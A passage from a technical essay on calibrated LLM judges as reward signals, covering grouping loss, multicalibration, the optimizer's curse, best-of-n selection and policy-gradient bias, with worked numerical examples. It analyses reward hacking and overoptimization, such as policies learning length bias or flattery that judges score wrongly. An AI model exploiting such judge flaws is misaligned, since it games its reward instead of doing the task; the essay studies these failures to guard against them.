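which in the example is 0.07 = 0.01 + 0.06. The variance of Q belongs to the answers, so a judge can't change it. Whatever a better judge adds to the resolution comes off the grouping loss, and when the scores of a calibrated judge equal true quality nothing is left to hide. Tasche also shows that calibrating a raw score leaves no grouping loss if the raw score ranks cases strictly in order of their true probability. The judge in the example fails this condition, because it ranks long answers that are correct 40 percent of the time above short ones that are correct 60 percent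 of the time.

Because of the square root, halving the largest possible bias requires cutting the grouping loss to a quarter. A low grouping loss also protects only weakly against bias on rare features. If the grouping loss is 0.0025, the judge's mean errors on two equally common kinds of answer can differ by at most 0.1. If one kind makes up 1 percent of the answers, they can differ by 0.5. A grouping loss this low therefore still allows the flaw in the first section, which appeared in one answer in a hundred and raised the score by 0.5.

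### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Both requirements come from fairness research and apply within groups of answers, so checking them can reveal errors that a reliability diagram misses. In *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017) worried about predictors of, say, loan repayment that give every member of a disadvantaged community the same low probability. Such a predictor can be calibrated on the community as a whole and still cause members who would repay to be denied loans.

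Choose a collection of groups, and for each group let g be 1 for answers in it and 0 for the others. In the notation of Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, adapted to judges, the two requirements are

- multiaccuracy: E[g · (Y − S)] ≈ 0 for every group,
- multicalibration: E[g · (Y − v) | S = v] ≈ 0 for every group and every score v.

The judge of the 200 answers fails both. For the group of long answers, the multiaccuracy average is −0.12. This equals −B because a calibrated judge has the right mean score overall, so the ā in the definition of B drops out. So for a calibrated judge, multiaccuracy on a group means having no directional bias with respect to membership of that group. *Multicalibration as Boosting for Regression* (Globus-Harris, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) uses a definition in which g can be any numerical function, so it also covers features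 such as word count.

A judge with no directional bias on length can still rank long answers wrongly. Suppose a judge gives scores of 0.6 and 0.4, each to 50 long answers and 50 short ones. Among answers scored 0.6, 40 percent of the long ones and 80 percent of the short ones are correct. Among those scored 0.4, the figures are 60 percent and 20 percent. The judge is calibrated. Long and short answers both have a mean score of 0.5 and a success rate of 50 percent, so B is zero and the judge is multiaccurate for length. But the long answers with the higher score are correct less often than those with the lower score. The judge is therefore not multicalibrated, which would require long answers scored 0.6 to be correct 60 percent of the time. Gopalan and colleagues also study conditions between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, including one that weights each error by the score. It requires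 E[g · S · (Y − S)] ≈ 0, which they prove is enough to rule out overconfidence within a group. The judge fails this condition because the expectation is −0.01 for the long answers.

For the original 200 answers, a judge that gave every long answer 0.28 and every short one 0.72 would be multicalibrated for length, and its Brier score would be 0.20 instead of 0.24. A judge that gave each answer the success rate of its row in the table (0.4, 0.9, 0.1 or 0.6) would also be multicalibrated for length, with a Brier score of 0.18.

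Both guarantees cover only the groups in the collection. A judge that is multicalibrated for length may still favour a confident tone. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues settled for groups that a simple computation can pick out, such as those defined by a combination of four attributes. Requiring calibration on every possible group would amount to requiring perfect predictions, which no one can learn from a small sample. The number of groups matters less than which ones they are. As Globus-Harris and colleagues point out, a predictor that always gives the overall success rate is still approximately multicalibrated on a very large number of randomly chosen groups.

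*A CallM Judge is a Better Judge*, from October 2026, applies the idea to language models that compare answers. It groups comparisons by which answer came first, which is longer and which comes from the judge's own model family. It defines a judge's bias on a group as the largest average error, in either direction, within any band of scores. This bias is 0.30 for the long answers in the example. Unlike B, the measure has no sign, and it also counts overconfidence and uniform shifts. The paper proves that calibration alone barely limits this bias. For any group containing at most half of the comparisons, a judge that always returns 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated and still be off by 0.5 on average within the group.

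### Bias, information and noise in human forecasters

Research on human forecasting uses the word "bias" for something else. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, present a model, BIN for short, that splits the errors of forecasters into three parts. Each event has a hidden quantity Z, the sum of all the evidence for and against it, and the event happens if Z is positive. The forecaster forms an estimate Z₀ of this quantity and turns it into a probability. Then

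- bias is the mean of Z₀ minus the mean of Z,
- information is the covariance of Z₀ and Z,
- noise is the variance of Z₀ minus that covariance.

Two tosses of a fair coin illustrate the difference between information, noise and bias. Suppose forecasters must estimate the probability of two heads, which is 0.25 before either toss. One forecaster learns the result of the first toss and says 0.5 after heads and 0 after tails. This variation is information. Another learns the result of an unrelated toss and mistakes it for the first one. Her forecasts also switch between 0.5 and 0, but the variation is noise. A third sees the first toss but believes that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time. He is biased because his forecasts of 0.6 and 0 average 0.30 instead of 0.25.

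The data came from a tournament, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events between 2011 and 2015. The organizers picked the top 2 percent each year as "superforecasters" and put them in teams. The table compares their forecasts with those of untrained individuals on 140 questions, 30 days before each answer became known. An information value of 1 would mean knowing every answer in advance.

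| | Untrained individuals | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.36 | −0.09 |
| Information | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Noise | 1.02 | 0.28 |
| Brier score | 0.19 | 0.08 |

The positive bias means untrained forecasters expected too much change from the status quo. Across all their comparisons, Satopää and colleagues estimate that eliminating noise would lower the ordinary forecasters' Brier score by roughly 50 percent, eliminating bias would lower it by about 25 percent, and perfect information would lower it by the remaining 25 percent. Even a course meant to correct biases worked mainly by reducing noise.

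The BIN model can count a judge's directional bias as noise, so we shouldn't conclude from it that directional bias is a smaller problem than noise. Bias in the model is a uniform shift, the kind that centring the feature removes from B. A judge that overrates long answers and underrates short ones by the same amount can have no bias in this sense. If length is unrelated to correctness, the model counts the score variation that length causes as noise, which it defines as variation unrelated to the outcome. It also counts overconfidence as noise. Satopää and colleagues acknowledge that the noise term may absorb systematic effects that the model leaves out.

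Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, found that simple averaging of people's forecasts helps almost entirely by reducing noise. Averaging several judges' scores would likewise cancel their independent errors, but if the judges all favour long answers, the average will too.

An older approach to human judgment, the lens model, comes closer to directional bias. It compares the weight a forecaster gives each cue with the weight the cue deserves. Researchers have to know the cues to use it, so Satopää and colleagues consider it better suited to the laboratory than to a tournament with questions on topics as varied as bond yields and Ebola.

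## When choosing by a calibrated score is safe

The judge of the 200 answers is perfectly calibrated but has a large length bias. If the policy draws two answers and returns the one with the higher score, its success rate still rises from 50 to 55 percent. Under certain conditions, choosing by a calibrated score cannot lower average answer quality, whatever the score's biases. This is the strongest argument for calibration, and it comes partly from decision analysis.

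### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company estimates the value of several projects and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the company should expect the chosen project to be worth less than its estimate, even if the company's estimates are right on average. In the paper's simplest example, three projects are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the chosen project falls short by that much on average. With 30 projects, the shortfall would be about 2.

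The shortfall is smaller when the projects really differ, because the best one then often wins on merit. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, it is 0.54, and if they are two apart, it is 0.21. (The original paper gave 0.22 and 0.05. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the difference to an error in their simulation.)

The estimates V in this example are unbiased, meaning that among projects with the same true value μ, the estimates average to μ (E[V | μ] = μ). But the company knows V, not μ, so it needs the reverse, that among projects with the same estimate V, the true values average to V (E[μ | V] = V). This is calibration applied to values instead of probabilities.

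*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is to replace each estimate with its posterior mean, the average true value to expect given the estimate and what one knew beforehand. Suppose the projects' true values have a mean of 0, and both the true values and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. Half of the variance in the estimates then comes from real differences between projects, and the posterior mean is half the estimate. With three projects, the highest estimate averages 1.20, but that project's true value averages only 0.60. Its posterior mean also averages 0.60, so there is no disappointment on average. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives the same rule for systems that test several changes and keep the best. It estimates the winner's true advantage over the average candidate as its measured advantage times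 the share of the measured variance that comes from real differences between candidates.

If all the estimates are equally noisy, halving them doesn't change which project ranks highest. If some are noisier than others, adjusting each for its noise can change the ranking. An estimate of 1.6 with an error variance of 1 gives a posterior mean of 0.8, while an estimate of 1.2 with an error variance of 0.25 gives 0.96, so the project with the lower estimate is the better choice.

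Choosing by the posterior mean, which is the average true quality at each score, helps most when errors are occasionally huge. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n with a score equal to true quality plus an independent error. With normal errors, quality never falls as n grows, as Gao and colleagues had also found. Heavy-tailed errors are very large much more often than normal ones, so an extreme score is almost all error. Quality then rises at first but eventually returns to the reference policy's average. In the paper's simulations with the heaviest tails, quality had clearly started to fall by n = 512. Choosing by the posterior mean would prevent this decline, because responses with extreme scores would be rated about average and no longer be chosen.

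*Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* argues that posterior means remove disappointment only if the prior beliefs behind them are correct. It proposes also requiring calibration, meaning that nobody can improve the estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to their size. A record of past estimates and outcomes can test this, but the essay says it helps little with extreme values that have rarely occurred.

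### Acting on calibrated forecasts

A second argument comes from game theory. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) studies a game played repeatedly by two players. Each forecasts the other's next move and chooses the best reply to that forecast. If both players' forecasts are calibrated, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, in which neither could gain by following a rule such as "whenever I would play A, play B instead". *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents* (Roth and Shi, 2024) defines a player's swap regret as the most that such a rule would have gained them, on average per round.

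*Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with umbrellas. A calibrated forecaster puts the chance of rain at 20 percent on half the days and at 80 percent on the other half. Someone who carries an umbrella only when the forecast exceeds 50 percent makes the right choice on 80 percent of days, and would not do better by switching actions at either forecast. In general, when the forecast is v, the decision maker takes the action that is best if the event has probability v. If the forecasts are calibrated, the event happens on a share v of those occasions, so no other action would have done better on them.

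Conversely, if forecasts are miscalibrated, trusting them leaves swap regret in at least one decision. Small errors cause little regret, since for payoffs between 0 and 1 it is at most twice the ECE (computed without bins). Someone who trusts a judge with an ECE of 0.03 therefore loses at most 0.06 compared with the best swap, whatever they use the scores for. Any single use requires less than full calibration. According to Roth and Shi, the forecasts only need to be right on average over the occasions that lead to each action. For example, accepting or rejecting answers at a threshold of 0.5 only requires the mean score to equal the success rate among the accepted answers and among the rejected ones.

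Swap regret compares a decision maker only with others who use the same forecasts. In the 200-answer example, accepting every answer that scores above 0.5 leaves no swap regret, although a rule based on length would be right more often. Optimization also changes which answers the policy gives, whereas carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather. Using a judge for optimization therefore needs a separate justification.

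### The matching result for judges

Take a single prompt x, and suppose the judge is calibrated on it. Among the answers that the reference policy would give to this prompt and the judge would score at v, a share v are correct. Now let an optimizer produce a new policy

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · w(s(x, y))

in which the factor w depends on the answer only through its score. Two answers with the same score get the same factor, so their relative frequency doesn't change. If 60 percent of the answers scored 0.6 were long before, 60 percent of them are long afterwards. The success rate at each score therefore stays the same too, which means that the judge is still calibrated under the new policy, and

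share of correct answers under π = average score under π

The average score cannot fall if w never decreases as the score rises. The factors average to 1 under the reference policy, so the change in the average score is the covariance of S and w(S) under that policy. If two answers are drawn independently from it, with scores S and S′, the product (S − S′)(w(S) − w(S′)) is never negative, because the higher score never has the smaller factor. The average of this product is twice the covariance, so the covariance can't be negative either, and true quality stays the same or rises.

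The exact KL-regularized optimum has this form, with w(v) = exp(v/β)/Z(x). Best-of-n does too. If no two answers have the same score, its w(v) is n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the reference policy's answers that score below v. Breaking ties at random doesn't affect the argument.

If the 200 answers in the example all respond to one prompt, best-of-2 returns an answer scored 0.6 unless both draws score 0.4, so it returns one 75 percent of the time. The success rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55 percent. With β = 0.1, the odds of a score of 0.6 grow by a factor of exp(2), about 7.4. Answers scored 0.6 then make up 88 percent of the total, and the success rate is about 58 percent. The length bias also raises the share of long answers from 50 to about 58 percent. Quality still improves because the mix of long and short answers at each score is the one for which the score is calibrated.

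How much the policy improves depends on the judge's resolution. When β is large, the KL-regularized optimum raises the success rate by roughly the resolution divided by β. With the example's resolution of 0.01, β = 1 gives a success rate of about 51 percent.

Quality is safe under weaker conditions than calibration. Gui and colleagues prove that if the success rate never falls as the score rises, the quality of best-of-n never falls as n grows. The covariance argument gives the same result for the KL-regularized optimum, so squaring a calibrated judge's scores would not harm quality in either case. Calibration also makes the average score an accurate forecast of the success rate after optimization, as posterior means did for the company choosing a project.

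Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four courses that true quality can take as selection becomes stronger. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Calibration on the prompt rules out every course that includes a fall. (Khalaf and colleagues conclude that quality never turns more than once, but the theorem that Gui and colleagues prove allows as many turns as the success rate itself makes as the score rises.)

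Agnihotri and Kapoor also favor calibrated rewards because, they argue, such rewards make the KL-regularized objective a Bayesian update. This is exactly true if the reward is the logarithm of the judge's probability and β is 1. The optimal policy is then proportional to π_ref(y | x) · s(x, y), which is Bayes' rule with the reference policy as the prior and the score as the probability that the answer is correct. Their training instead used the probability itself as the reward, with β = 0.001. At the exact optimum, an extra 0.01 of score would then multiply an answer's odds by about 22,000.

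In one experiment, researchers used GRPO to train a model with 1.7 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The rewards came from a calibrated judge that the researchers' company had built and that had no access to the reference answers. Accuracy on the MATH500 test set rose from 72.2 to 76.8 percent, compared with 76.9 percent for a policy trained on the answer key. Random rewards added only 0.65 points, so the judge's scores seem to have caused the improvement. It is less clear how much of the improvement came from calibration, because the judge was also good at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

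### The conditions

The derivation assumes that

- the judge is calibrated on each prompt separately,
- it is calibrated on the reference policy's own answers, since these are what the optimizer reweights,
- the optimizer reweights answers by their score alone.

A judge tested on another model's answers may not meet the condition about the reference policy. Best-of-n and the exact KL-regularized optimum reweight answers by score alone, but training a network by gradient steps may not, because the network can learn to write longer answers in general.

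Near-calibration is also a weak guarantee. Suppose a flaw like the one in the first section appears in 1 percent of answers. If those answers score 0.99 and are all wrong, while the rest score 0.5 and half of them are correct, the ECE is only 0.01. But best-of-64 returns a flawed answer 47 percent of the time, and the success rate falls from 49.5 to 26 percent. Best-of-n can make an answer up to n times as likely as before, so it can multiply the calibration error by as much as n. The flawed answers' scores are the rare extreme values that *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* warned about.

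### Calibrated over all prompts, wrong on each one

Developers usually measure calibration over many prompts at once. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard, and the policy's answers are either polished or plain in style.

| Prompts | Style | Share of answers | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | polished | 80% | 80% |
| Easy | plain | 20% | 90% |
| Hard | polished | 20% | 10% |
| Hard | plain | 80% | 20% |

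A judge that looks only at style gives polished answers a score of 0.66 and plain ones 0.34. In a sample of 100 answers to easy prompts and 100 to hard ones, half the answers are polished and half are plain. Of the 100 polished answers, 66 are correct (64 on easy prompts and 2 on hard ones). Of the 100 plain answers, 34 are correct (18 on easy prompts and 16 on hard ones). The judge is therefore perfectly calibrated over all prompts, even though plain answers are correct more often on every prompt.

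This reversal is called Simpson's paradox: a difference that exists within every group changes direction when the groups are pooled. Here polished answers have a better overall record because the policy writes most of them on easy prompts. An optimizer can change how the policy answers prompts but not how hard they are, and these scores lead it to replace plain answers with polished ones.

| Policy | Average score | Correct |
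|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.50 | 50% |
| Best-of-2 | 0.55 | 48% |
| KL-regularized optimum, β = 0.1 | 0.64 | 46% |
| Every answer polished | 0.66 | 45% |
| Every answer plain | 0.34 | 55% |

Most answers to easy prompts were already polished, so most of the new polished answers are on hard prompts. At β = 0.1, the hard prompts' share of all polished answers rises from 20 to 46 percent. The success rate among answers scored 0.66 therefore drops to 47 percent, and the judge is no longer calibrated even over all prompts. A judge calibrated on each prompt would have scored polished answers 0.8 on easy prompts and 0.1 on hard ones, and unpolished answers 0.9 and 0.2. Best-of-2 with those scores would have raised the success rate to about 52 percent.

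The pooled scores are still useful for other decisions. A website choosing which of these answers to publish could keep the ones that scored 0.66 and be right 66 percent of the time instead of 50. The result on swap regret covers this kind of decision. Choosing between two answers to the same prompt is different, because the prompt is equally difficult for both.

Miscalibration on individual prompts isn't always harmful, because adding the same amount to every score for a prompt changes neither the best-of-n choice nor the KL-regularized optimum. Agnihotri and Kapoor also trained on just the 1,758 problems that their model mostly failed. The judge's scores on these problems averaged 0.28, although only 17 percent of the answers were correct. Accuracy on MATH500 still rose by 1.9 points, though training with the answer key raised it somewhat more.

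A pooled test can nevertheless measure mostly differences between prompts. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels overall, but only 0.27 within prompts, and 81 percent of the variance in the labels was between prompts. Picking the highest-scored answer achieved 21 percent of the improvement that perfect selection would have brought. This was partly because the scoring was coarse, with two answers to the same prompt getting identical scores in about two-thirds of comparisons. The paper mentions Simpson's paradox as a risk of such pooled measures, though here the relationship within prompts was weaker, not reversed.

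Checking calibration on each prompt separately would take many labelled answers per prompt. For best-of-n, Gui and colleagues use a test that needs fewer labels. They rank the answers to each prompt by score, then average the success rate at each rank over all the prompts. If this average never falls as the rank rises, best-of-n cannot lower the average success rate. The test would reveal the problem in the example with polished answers.

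Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers per prompt. They found few cases, all in code generation, in which increasing n in best-of-n selection lowered the success rate. They also deliberately caused a failure by giving a reward model the answers to mathematics problems without the questions. Accuracy then peaked at n = 4 and was 6 points lower at n = 256, and the top 1 percent of answers by score were correct less often than average. A test with 32 answers per prompt can easily miss this kind of defect, because the top 1 percent has little influence on best-of-n until n approaches 100.

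## Why calibration does not fix the direction of training

Selecting answers by a calibrated score is safe only if the optimizer changes each answer's probability according to that answer's score alone. Best-of-n does this, but training a neural network generally doesn't, because the same weights produce every answer. A training step that makes one long answer more likely tends to make other long answers more likely too, including wrong ones that the judge scored low. The policy therefore learns whichever habits go with high scores, and these can include bad habits even when the judge is calibrated.

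### Training shifts shared habits

Tomihari (2026), in *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models*, derived a formula for how one training step changes the probability of a given next word in a text. Every sampled answer contributes to the change in proportion to its reward and its similarity to that text, which depends partly on the network's internal representations. In two models with about 3 billion parameters, the representations of different samples had average cosine similarities of 0.61 and 0.66, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Rewarding one answer therefore also changes the probabilities of many others.

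Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) observed the spillover directly in *Echo Chamber*. They trained small models from scratch on mathematics solutions in several recognizable formats, some in code and some in prose, and then rewarded correct final answers. Within one pass over the training problems, a model typically wrote almost everything in a single format, usually the most accurate one. But when the researchers doubled one dataset's share of the original training mixture, the model settled on that dataset's format, even though another had been more accurate at the start. The researchers checked answers against a key, so even a correct reward does not guarantee that the model ends up with the best habit.

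Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, tested how general such changes are. They froze a model and added one vector to the output of each of several layers, keeping each vector the same for every prompt and word. They trained these vectors to imitate a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. On most tasks, the vectors recovered over 85 percent of that version's gain. A fixed vector can't single out individual answers, so much of the gain must come from a general shift in how the model works. Later layers can still turn the same shift into different effects in different contexts. The method worked poorly in layers near the output and when the imitated model had not been trained with reinforcement learning.

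Habits can still depend on the prompt. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes policies that learned to use different strategies for different types of problem. A policy might learn to give long answers to geometry problems and short answers to arithmetic problems, but all its geometry answers would still share the habit of being long.

Length is the most familiar case. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), GRPO with a length-biased reward doubled the average answer length of an 8-billion-parameter model on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word fragments). A modified method raised the benchmark score from 77.2 to 92.8 with almost no change in length, so the policy could improve without longer answers.

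### The policy gradient

Let θ stand for the policy's weights. The average score on a prompt is the sum, over all possible answers, of each answer's probability times its score S. Only the probabilities depend on θ, and the gradient of a probability π is π times the gradient of log π. The gradient of the average score is therefore

E[S · g], where g = ∇ log π(y | x)

For each weight, g gives the rate at which the answer's log probability rises as that weight increases. Training samples answers, multiplies each one's g by its score, and moves the weights in the direction of the average of these products. Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved the general theorem, which also covers sequences of decisions, in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*.

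Probabilities sum to one, so g averages to zero over the policy's answers. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt therefore leaves the expected gradient unchanged, and E[S · g] is the covariance between score and g. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026) express this in terms of pairs in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*. Without the division by the standard deviation, the GRPO gradient averages, over pairs of answers to the same prompt, the difference in reward times the difference in gradient, so the weights move toward whatever the higher-scoring answers have more of.

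### The argument that calibration removes bias

Shum and colleagues argue in an appendix that a calibrated judge gives the right expected gradient. The argument below uses Y to denote whether an answer is correct.

1. If the score is the reward, the expected update is E[S · g].
2. The ideal update would use actual correctness, E[Y · g].
3. If the judge is calibrated, E[Y | S] = S.
4. Therefore E[S · g] = E[Y · g], and the judge does not bias the update.
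5. If the judge is miscalibrated, the bias is E[(S − E[Y | S]) · g], and the ECE roughly tracks its size.

The first three statements hold if the judge is calibrated on the policy's own answers. The fourth does not follow. The calibrated judge that gives every answer 0.5 is a counterexample, because its expected gradient is 0.5 · E[g], which is zero. The argument implies that this judge would train a policy as well as an answer key does.

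The mistake is replacing Y with S. Calibration allows this when Y is multiplied by any function of the score, so that E[Y · f(S)] = E[S · f(S)], because all answers with the same score have the same f(S), and among them Y averages to S. Best-of-n reweights each answer by a function of its score, so the replacement is safe for selection. But g is not a function of the score. A long answer and a short one can both score 0.6 and push the weights in opposite directions, so it matters which of them is correct.

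The appendix also states that miscalibration always adds variance to the gradient. This is wrong too, because halving all of a calibrated judge's scores makes the judge miscalibrated but cuts the variance to a quarter.

### The missing term

To find the exact error, take the answers with a given score. For any two quantities, the average of the product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

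E[Y · g | S] = E[Y | S] · E[g | S] + Cov(Y, g | S)

For a calibrated judge, the first term on the right is S · E[g | S], which is what the judge's own gradient contributes at that score. Averaging over all scores gives

E[Y · g] − E[S · g] = E[Cov(Y, g | S)]

The judge's gradient is right only if, among answers with the same score, correctness is on average unrelated to the direction the answers push the weights.

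*Omnipredictors* (2021) gives an identity that makes the covariance easier to interpret. When Y is 0 or 1, its covariance with another quantity equals the success rate times the difference between that quantity's average over correct answers and its average over all answers. In the example of 200 answers, 60 percent of the answers scored 0.6 are correct. Long answers make up 60 percent of the answers at that score but only 40 percent of the correct ones, so the covariance of correctness with length is 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = −0.12.

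The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the gap for each weight:

|E[Cov(Y, g | S)]| ≤ √(grouping loss) × √(average variance of g at a given score)

A judge whose scores equal true quality has no grouping loss, so its gradient is exact. Otherwise, the limit on the gradient's error depends on how much quality the score leaves out and how much answers with the same score differ in the habits that training can change. The method of Perez-Lebel and colleagues can't show that this error is small, because it estimates only a lower bound on the grouping loss.

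For a judge that isn't calibrated, write C for the success rate at each score. The full error is then

E[S · g] − E[Y · g] = E[(S − C) · g] − E[Cov(Y, g | S)]

Shum and colleagues' formula for the bias includes only the first term on the right, which corresponds to the calibration loss in the Brier score. It omits the second term, which corresponds to the grouping loss, and the ECE gives no information about that term.

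*Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) gives a different limit on the gradient error for verifiers that return pass or fail. The limit is the verifier's error rate times the largest possible size of g. The gradient error can come close to this limit when the verifier's mistakes fall on answers that all push the weights the same way. Mistakes that push in different directions partly cancel, so two verifiers with the same error rate can bias training by very different amounts.

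### A policy that controls only length

Suppose the 200 answers come from a policy with one adjustable weight, which sets the share of long answers through the logistic function and changes nothing else. Half the answers are long, so g is 0.5 for a long answer and −0.5 for a short one, and the gradient is therefore the covariance with length.

| | Long answers | Short answers | Gradient toward length |
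|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 0.52 | 0.48 | +0.01 |
| Success rate | 28% | 72% | −0.11 |

The judge pushes the policy toward long answers, but the correct push is toward short ones and eleven times as strong. The gap of −0.12 equals the limit in size, since √0.06 × √0.24 = 0.12. If training continues until every answer is long, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.52 while accuracy falls from 50 to 28 percent.

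A KL penalty slows this but does not reverse it. With β = 0.1, the best length-only policy under the judge's scores writes long answers 60 percent of the time and is right about 46 percent of the time. An optimizer that could reweight every answer by its score would reach about 58 percent accuracy with the same judge and the same β. The judge was perfectly calibrated on the policy's own answers when training began, so the policy drifting away from the answers used to test the judge cannot explain the wrong first step.

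*All-Action Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) notes that bias in the gradient can speed up learning or slow it down, depending on whether the bias points along the true gradient or against it. A small step along the judge's gradient improves accuracy as long as that gradient has a positive dot product with the true one. If the policy has only one weight, this means the two gradients have the same sign. A policy with many weights can improve overall while picking up a bad habit.

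Suppose the policy can also adjust how often it checks its working. Half of its answers include a check, independently of their length. Answers with a check are correct 65 percent of the time and score 0.58 on average, while those without one are correct 35 percent of the time and score 0.42. For this habit, the judge's gradient is 0.04 and the true gradient is 0.075. The dot product of the two gradients over both habits is 0.04 × 0.075 − 0.01 × 0.11, or about 0.002, so accuracy rises at first. The table shows how the policy changes during plain gradient training, assuming that the effects of the two habits are additive.

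| Point in training | Answers with a check | Long answers | Average score | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 50% |
| Highest accuracy | 83% | 62% | 0.56 | 55% |
| End | 100% | 100% | 0.60 | 43% |

The policy first learns to check its answers, because the judge rewards checking more strongly than length. Once most answers include a check, the policy can gain little more from checking, but the judge still rewards longer answers. Accuracy rises and then falls while the score keeps climbing. This is the pattern of overoptimization, and it occurred even though the calibration error was zero at the start. A policy that always checked and kept its answers short would be right 87 percent of the time.

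*Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong length bias in a critic, a network trained to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would turn out correct. The critic scored a correct solution above an incorrect one 96 percent of the time across all problems, and 84 percent of the time when both solutions were to the same problem. But among solutions to the same problem with the same outcome, it tended to score longer ones lower, with a correlation of −0.43. When the researchers used the raw score as the reward, the policy's answers became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps, and the policy stopped reasoning.

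Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the length effect from the score. At its best, a policy trained on the corrected score solved 29.2 percent of a set of competition problems, compared with a best of 25.0 percent for one trained on the answer key. The gain didn't last, and answers drifted shorter or longer depending on the strength of the correction. Length finally stayed stable, to within 13 percent, when they turned the corrected score into a pass or fail, so that the policy got no extra reward for raising a score further above the threshold. They call the correction and threshold "calibration", though neither makes the scores match success rates. These runs show how quickly a policy can find a habit that a very accurate judge scores wrongly, but they don't show what a perfectly calibrated critic would have done.

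### What would repair the direction

The judge's expected gradient is exact when

E[g · (Y − S)] = 0

This is the multiaccuracy condition, with g in place of group membership. The judge's errors have to be uncorrelated with every feature the policy can move, but they can be any size on features the policy can't move.

Sutton and colleagues proved a version of this for learned value estimates. If the estimate's error is orthogonal to the policy's gradient, the estimate can replace the true value without changing the expected update. One way to make the error orthogonal is to fit the estimate by least squares on the same features that the policy uses. For the length-only policy, the fitted judge is the one that gives every long answer 0.28 and every short one 0.72, and its gradient is exactly −0.11.

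A judge can steer training in the right direction without being calibrated. Suppose the original judge's score is lowered by 0.24 for every long answer and raised by 0.24 for every short one. Long answers now average 0.28 and short ones 0.72, which match their true success rates, so the gradient is exact. The four resulting scores are 0.36, 0.84, 0.16 and 0.64, while the corresponding success rates are 40, 90, 10 and 60 percent. The correction therefore raises the ECE from 0 to about 0.05, even though it reverses the direction of training from wrong to right.

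Multicalibration would also be enough. *HappyMap* (2023) cites a definition that limits the covariance between the outcome and each chosen function at every score level. If those functions include g and the judge is calibrated, the same limit applies to the covariance between the gap and g. This condition is stronger than necessary for the gradient, because covariances at different scores may cancel.

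A real policy has billions of weights, so its g has billions of components. g also changes as the policy learns, which is why Sutton and colleagues' convergence proof refits the value estimate at every step. A few fixed vectors can reproduce much of what training does, so the habits that matter may be far fewer, but someone still has to find them. Correcting only the obvious ones can backfire. Lamparth and colleagues warn that removing one bias redirects the pressure to features correlated with it, and that correcting for length is most likely to shift it to flattering the user and expressing confidence. The judge also has to be capable of the correction. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) points out that a multiaccurate predictor must be complex enough to capture how each feature is related to the outcome.

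### What miscalibration does distort

Suppose a judge's scores on a prompt are k times the calibrated ones, plus a constant. The constant drops out of the gradient, leaving k · E[S · g]. This has the same direction as the gradient from calibrated scores but is k times as long, as if someone had multiplied the learning rate by k.

When a judge scales score gaps by a factor k that differs between prompts, the prompts have unequal influence on shared habits. This miscalibration can reverse the direction of training for a habit that helps on some prompts and hurts on others. Suppose longer answers are better on hard prompts and worse on easy ones, with true gradients toward length of +0.06 and −0.04. With equal numbers of each, the average is +0.01. If the judge is right about hard prompts but doubles every score gap on easy ones, the average becomes −0.01, and the policy learns to write shorter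 answers.

GRPO removes this distortion because dividing by the standard deviation cancels k on each prompt. But the division also weights prompts differently, even with a perfect verifier. The standard deviation is 0.5 on a prompt where half the answers pass and 0.33 on one where one in eight passes, so the difference between a pass and a fail counts one and a half times as much on the second prompt. Wang and colleagues left the division out of their GRPO baseline, citing work that found the estimate unbiased without it.

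Nonlinear distortions of the score scale can also change the direction of the gradient on a single prompt. For example, a calibrated judge might give scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 equally often, with long answers making up 40, 70 and 40 percent of the answers at those scores. Long and short answers both average 0.5, so there is no pressure on length. If we square the scores, long answers average 0.30 and short ones 0.32, and training begins to favour short answers. Calibration rules out distortions of this sort, but not the errors that a calibrated score hides.

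### Two judges for coding agents

Shum and colleagues support their argument with the two judges from the first section, which were almost equally good at picking a successful attempt. Training was stable with judge A and collapsed with judge B. Judge A's ECE was about a third of judge B's.

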